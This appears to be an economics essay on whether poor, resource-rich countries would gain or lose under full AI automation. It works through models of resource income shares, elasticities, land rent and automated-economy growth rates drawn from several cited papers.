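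In the model, one country owns all the world's natural resources, N, and rich countries own the skilled labor, L. World output is

Y = L^g N^(1−g)

where g is between 0 and 1. In competitive markets, skilled labor earns the share g of world income and resources earn the rest, 1 − g. One can think of g as the fraction of production tasks that use skilled labor, so a technique that lets engineers do without materials in a few tasks raises g slightly. Under full automation machines would take the place of skilled labor, and the mathematics would be the same.

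Each 0.01 rise in g changes world output by ln(L/N) percent, where ln is the natural logarithm. Producers adopt the technique only if output rises, which requires N/L to be below 1. The exporter's income is (1 − g)Y, and each 0.01 rise in g changes it by this percentage:

ln(L/N) − 1/(1 − g)

The first term is the exporter's gain from a larger world economy, and the second is its loss from getting a smaller share of it. The loss exceeds the gain whenever N/L is above e^(−1/(1−g)).

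If g is 0.5, this threshold is 0.135. When N/L is 0.5, well above the threshold, raising g to 0.51 increases world output by 0.7 percent but cuts the exporter's share by 2 percent, from 50 to 49 percent, so its income falls by about 1.3 percent. Producers still use the technique because it saves them money. The exporter would gain along with everyone else only if resources were much scarcer, with N/L below 0.135.

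Most countries have both skilled workers and resources. With the same numbers, a country loses from the innovation if it has more than about twice as many resources per skilled worker as the world as a whole.

Resources earn far less than half of world income, and this makes exporters more vulnerable. If a new technique cuts the resource share from 5 percent to 4 percent, exporters lose a fifth of their income if world output stays the same, and output must grow by a quarter for them to break even. Few techniques could raise output that much on their own. We cannot use the model to estimate how likely such losses are, because nobody can measure N/L in the real world. The model also treats all resources as one, but Korinek and Stiglitz expect oil exporters to fare very differently from exporters of rare earths.

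### When machines replace only workers

The same paper also contains a much better result for resource owners. Korinek and Stiglitz add capital, K, to the model:

Y = K^a N^c L^(1−a−c)

Here automation raises a, capital's share of world output, and lowers labor's share by the same amount. Resource owners still get the share c, so their income grows as fast as world output.

Korinek and Stiglitz also consider machines that can fully replace workers, which is close to full automation. Investors keep building machines until the return falls to the lowest they will accept, and competition from the machines holds down wages. But nobody can build more land or copper ore, so in the long run all the gains from higher productivity go to the owners of natural resources. If machines could replace resources but not workers, the gains would go to workers instead.

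AI would probably replace both workers and some resources. Resource owners earn a share of world income, so if the world economy grew tenfold, they would be worse off than today only if that share fell below a tenth of its present level.

### Five percent of world income

The natural-resource share is the part of total income paid for the use of land, minerals and other natural resources. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, put it at about 5 percent and argue that even if the poorest countries owned all the natural resources on Earth, they would probably not earn more than 5 percent of world income from them for a long time. These countries own much less than that. Citing the economist Thomas Piketty, Trammell and Patel say that foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

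The 5 percent figure comes from *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024), which combines World Bank estimates for oil, gas, coal, minerals and timber with its own estimate of what cropland and pasture earn. The total is under 5 percent of world income, with no upward or downward trend since 1970. It was about 3 percent in 2019, so the 5 percent figure is, if anything, too high.

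Eden and Kuruc do not count fisheries, dam sites or urban land. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that including urban land would make the share much higher. But most of urban land's value comes from being near other people, which should matter less to a robot factory. Tuna licences and internet domains can fund a small island's government, but the revenue is tiny compared with world income. For poor states as a group, a cap of about 5 percent is probably close to right.

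A small share of a much larger economy can still be a lot of money. Resource owners get 5% of world income today. If world income grows tenfold and their share stays the same, they would get half as much as the whole world earns today, or roughly $7,000 a year for every person alive.

The outcome for a single country depends on how much of its income already comes from resources. A country that earns 90 from labor and 10 from resources would lose the 90 under full automation. If its resource income keeps pace with the world economy, its total income returns to 100 once world output has grown tenfold, though its share of world income is then a tenth of what it was. If foreigners own half the resources, world output has to grow about nineteenfold. A country with hardly any resource income could wait much longer, and its people would need something to live on in the meantime.

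Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, describes a more extreme version in which the United States produces, say, 99 percent of world output. People elsewhere could still be very rich in absolute terms, since 1 percent of an economy a thousand times larger than today's would be ten times today's world income. But the United States could not have 99 percent if resources in other countries still earned 2 or 3 percent. The example implies that those resources have become nearly worthless, or that American machines get most of their materials at home or in space.

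### Would the share stay small?

Since 1970 the world's labor and capital have grown much faster than its use of farmland, fresh water, timber or wild fish, yet natural resources' share of income has not risen. Eden and Kuruc infer that the elasticity of substitution between resources and other inputs is close to 1. This elasticity measures how far producers shift towards machines and labor when resources become 1 percent more expensive relative to those inputs. At a value of 1, resource prices rise just enough to keep the resource share constant as other inputs grow faster.

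The table below applies their formula to an economy in which machines have replaced labor. It starts from a resource share of 3 percent, multiplies all other inputs by 1,000 and keeps the quantity of resources fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Resource share | World output (today = 1) | Resource owners' income (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | 32 | 1,040 |
| 0.67 | 49% | 270 | 4,500 |
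| 1 | 3% | 810 | 810 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 940 | 31 |

A fairly small difference in elasticity determines whether resource owners get almost everything or almost nothing. Fifty years of data cannot show which row is right, because a thousandfold increase is far outside their range. Eden and Kuruc were studying population size and claim only that their results hold near historical levels. Resource income rises even in the last row, but the table leaves out resource-saving innovation, which could reduce that income.

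Trammell and Patel expect the share of income going to land and resources to approach 100 percent only near the limits of technology, when solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, predict instead that computing hardware, robots and other physical capital will earn nearly all income. They reason that AI software is easy to copy and human labor is no longer essential, so hardware limits growth. Their model omits land and minerals, so it could not have given resources a large share. But they warn that AI-run and human-run economies might come into conflict over energy, land and minerals.

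In these models, income goes to the owners of whatever is hardest to make more of. Hardware is scarce now, but a machine economy can build more hardware and cannot make more land on Earth. Owners of hardware would therefore probably do best at first, and owners of land and minerals later.

### What people would spend on land

Land is also valuable to people who want to live on it or visit it, and some poor states have very good beaches. Trammell and Patel suggest that the extremely rich might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach but would have no interest in ordinary houses around Kansas City.

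*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, by Song Zichen, gives a rule for when cheap automated goods raise the rent on something in fixed supply, such as a beach. With the symbols renamed, the rule is

R = k(T − G)

where R is the rent, T is everything people have to spend apart from the rent itself, G is their total spending on automated goods, and k measures how much they value the beach compared with the other things they buy. Rent rises only if G falls. A lower price for robots is not enough, because people may respond by buying so many more that they spend more on robots than before.

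The next table shows three cases calculated from Song's equations. Each person has 10 to spend, k is 1, and automated goods become 100 times cheaper. The cases differ in how quickly people lose interest in more automated goods.

| How quickly people lose interest | Spending on automated goods | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| Quickly | falls from 3.6 to 0.4 | rises from 6.4 to 9.6 |
| Moderately | stays at 6.7 | stays at 3.3 |
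| Slowly | rises from 8.5 to 9.8 | falls from 1.5 to 0.2 |

The model fits beaches better than copper because it treats the scarce asset as something that people enjoy directly and that producers of automated goods do not need. If more robots required more mines and solar farms, higher spending on robots could raise the rent on land instead of lowering it. Song's numbers come from simulations, so they do not show which case is likely.

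### Where would the machines go?

Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, is more hopeful about countries that now have little AI industry. In his 2026 contribution to a set of prize essays by Pannu, Erdil and Li, he argues that a country's output now depends on its natural resources, physical capital and people's skills, and on how efficiently it uses them, but that full automation would make people's skills irrelevant. He expects capital to flow to countries with plentiful resources and good policies, because it moves across borders more easily than workers do.

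Erdil uses "good policies" to mean political stability, protection from expropriation, quick permits, working power grids and low or no taxes on profits. He says a badly run country that managed all this "would attract a ridiculous amount of outside investment". He doubts that many will, and mentions a serious plot to overthrow Nigeria's president in September 2025. But he thinks today's leading countries could make mistakes too, for example by outlawing automation in important industries, which would give other countries a chance.

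The investment would raise a country's output, but its people might receive little of the income. For example, a foreign-owned robot factory might add 100 to national output, of which 97 is the return on the machines and 3 is rent for land and minerals. Unlike a factory today, it would pay no wages. If the government has abolished taxes on profits, as Erdil suggests, the country gets at most 3.

Trammell and Patel expect capital to become even more mobile, which would make the machines difficult to tax. They imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. If the investor earns 5 percent a year and reinvests it all in the other country, that country has twice as much of the capital as the first after about a decade. If machines earn 100 percent a year, this takes less than a year. Short-lived machines, like the chips in Paraguay's planned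 data centre, would also leave a host government little time to exploit an obsolescing bargain.

Land and minerals make a better tax base because their owners cannot move them abroad. But a government can collect no more than the rent they earn, which may be close to nothing for an ordinary site. Trammell and Patel point out that pasture in Montana costs around $920 an acre. Factories now have to be near suitable workers, but robot factories could be built in almost any empty place, and new technology may let them operate on the high seas or in space. SpaceX already has approval for data centres in orbit.

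Erdil and Trammell and Patel may both be right, but about different periods. Trammell and Patel say that factories can go anywhere only until natural resources become a serious bottleneck, which they think is a long way off. Before then, a factory that needs only flat ground and sunshine has thousands of possible sites, so the owner of any one of them would get very little under Nash's formula. Good government might influence the choice, but a poor state that offers it is competing with Canada and Australia. Once resources do become scarce, capital has to go where they are, and even a badly governed country might be able to charge a lot.

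Drawing on work by Tom Davidson, Trammell and Patel warn that whichever country attracts the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined. It could then ignore sanctions meant to stop it from undercutting other countries' taxes. A poor state could in principle be that country, but rich states start with far more machines.

### How soon would oil, metals and land run short?

How soon these shortages appear depends on how fast an automated economy grows. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) estimates the maximum growth rate from US government tables that show what each of 398 industries buys from the others. It assumes that robots and computers do all the work, that technology otherwise stays the same, and that all output goes into building more capacity. With plants operating day and night, the economy would double in less than a year. Construction delays and costlier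 mining and energy would lengthen the doubling time to 1.2 years, and consumption would lengthen it further, to about 2.2 years.

Binder also tested how much this growth would slow if resources were scarcer. The table shows some of his growth rates as doubling times, which exclude the effects of delays and consumption.

| Change to the economy | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|
| None | 10.6 |
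| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need 20 times as much capital | 11.1 |
| Oil and gas production needs 20 times as much capital | 35.7 |
| All mining and drilling needs 20 times as much capital | 50.1 |
| Solar power and batteries replace fossil fuels | 18.5 |
| Nuclear power replaces fossil fuels | 16.6 |

In Forethought's interview *How fast is post AGI growth*, Binder explains why scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. Metals hardly matter to the speed of growth, and he thinks copper and similar mines would realistically need only two to three times as much capital over the first several doublings.

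The owner of a good mine could still earn a lot. As miners turn to worse ore, the price has to cover the cost of production at the worst mine in use. If a ton of copper costs $10,000 to produce there and $4,000 at a better mine, the better mine earns $6,000 a ton in rent. Congo has unusually rich copper ore, so it could gain a lot even if copper supply never held back the world economy. Other countries' deposits and cheaper materials would still limit the price.

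Oil is different because enough new capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil. At Binder's slower rates, that would take roughly two to four years. Oil exporters would have a lot of bargaining power for a few years and then almost none. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that the consequences could be dire for countries that use oil revenue to buy food and other essentials.

Land would last longer. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 million megawatts. Solar panels that turn a fifth of the sunlight into electricity could supply that from about 0.4 percent of the world's land, an area a little smaller than Kenya. If energy use grew in step with the economy, and the economy doubled every 18.5 months, panels would cover a tenth of all land after about five doublings, or seven and a half years, and all of it after about eight doublings, or twelve and a half years.

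Owners of sunny land would have little bargaining power for most of that time. Australia alone has room for enough panels to supply about fourteen times the world's present energy use. Chad has a great deal of sunny desert, but buyers would turn to it only after they ran out of easier places. That might never happen, since nuclear plants need little land and Binder finds that they would allow slightly faster growth than solar power.

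All these dates are measured from when machines can do all the work, and they hold only if politics doesn't interfere. Binder's rates are maximums for current production methods, and he expects the United States to need several years just to shift from services to heavy industry. Better technology could speed up growth, but it could also reduce the resources each factory needs. At his 2.2-year doubling time, resource rents would take about seven years to make up the loss in the imagined country that lost 90 percent of its income.

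### What is scarce before land is

For the next few years, the scarcest inputs will mostly be manufactured. *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis* (Amoah, Brown and colleagues, 2026) argues that electrical equipment, power infrastructure and mineral processing will limit data centres more than AI chips will. Poor countries make little electrical equipment, but Indonesia processes nickel and Congo processes cobalt.

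In an interview with Reed (2026), Anton Leicht similarly advises middle powers to identify what stays scarce when intelligence is abundant and try to control it. AI might design a new medicine, for example, but someone still has to test it and build the plant that makes it. Europe, South Korea and Japan are already good at this kind of work. Even so, Leicht expects the United States to have more leverage than they do, and a reason to cut them out by building its own factories.

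Under full automation, machines could build new transformer factories and drug plants wherever their owners wanted them. Ore bodies and large rivers are harder to replace. But if Trammell and Patel are right about the timing, such resources would become very valuable only after poor states had spent years with little income from labor. Leicht warns that a country without economic leverage could do very little if the dominant power wanted its land, a military base or a resource.
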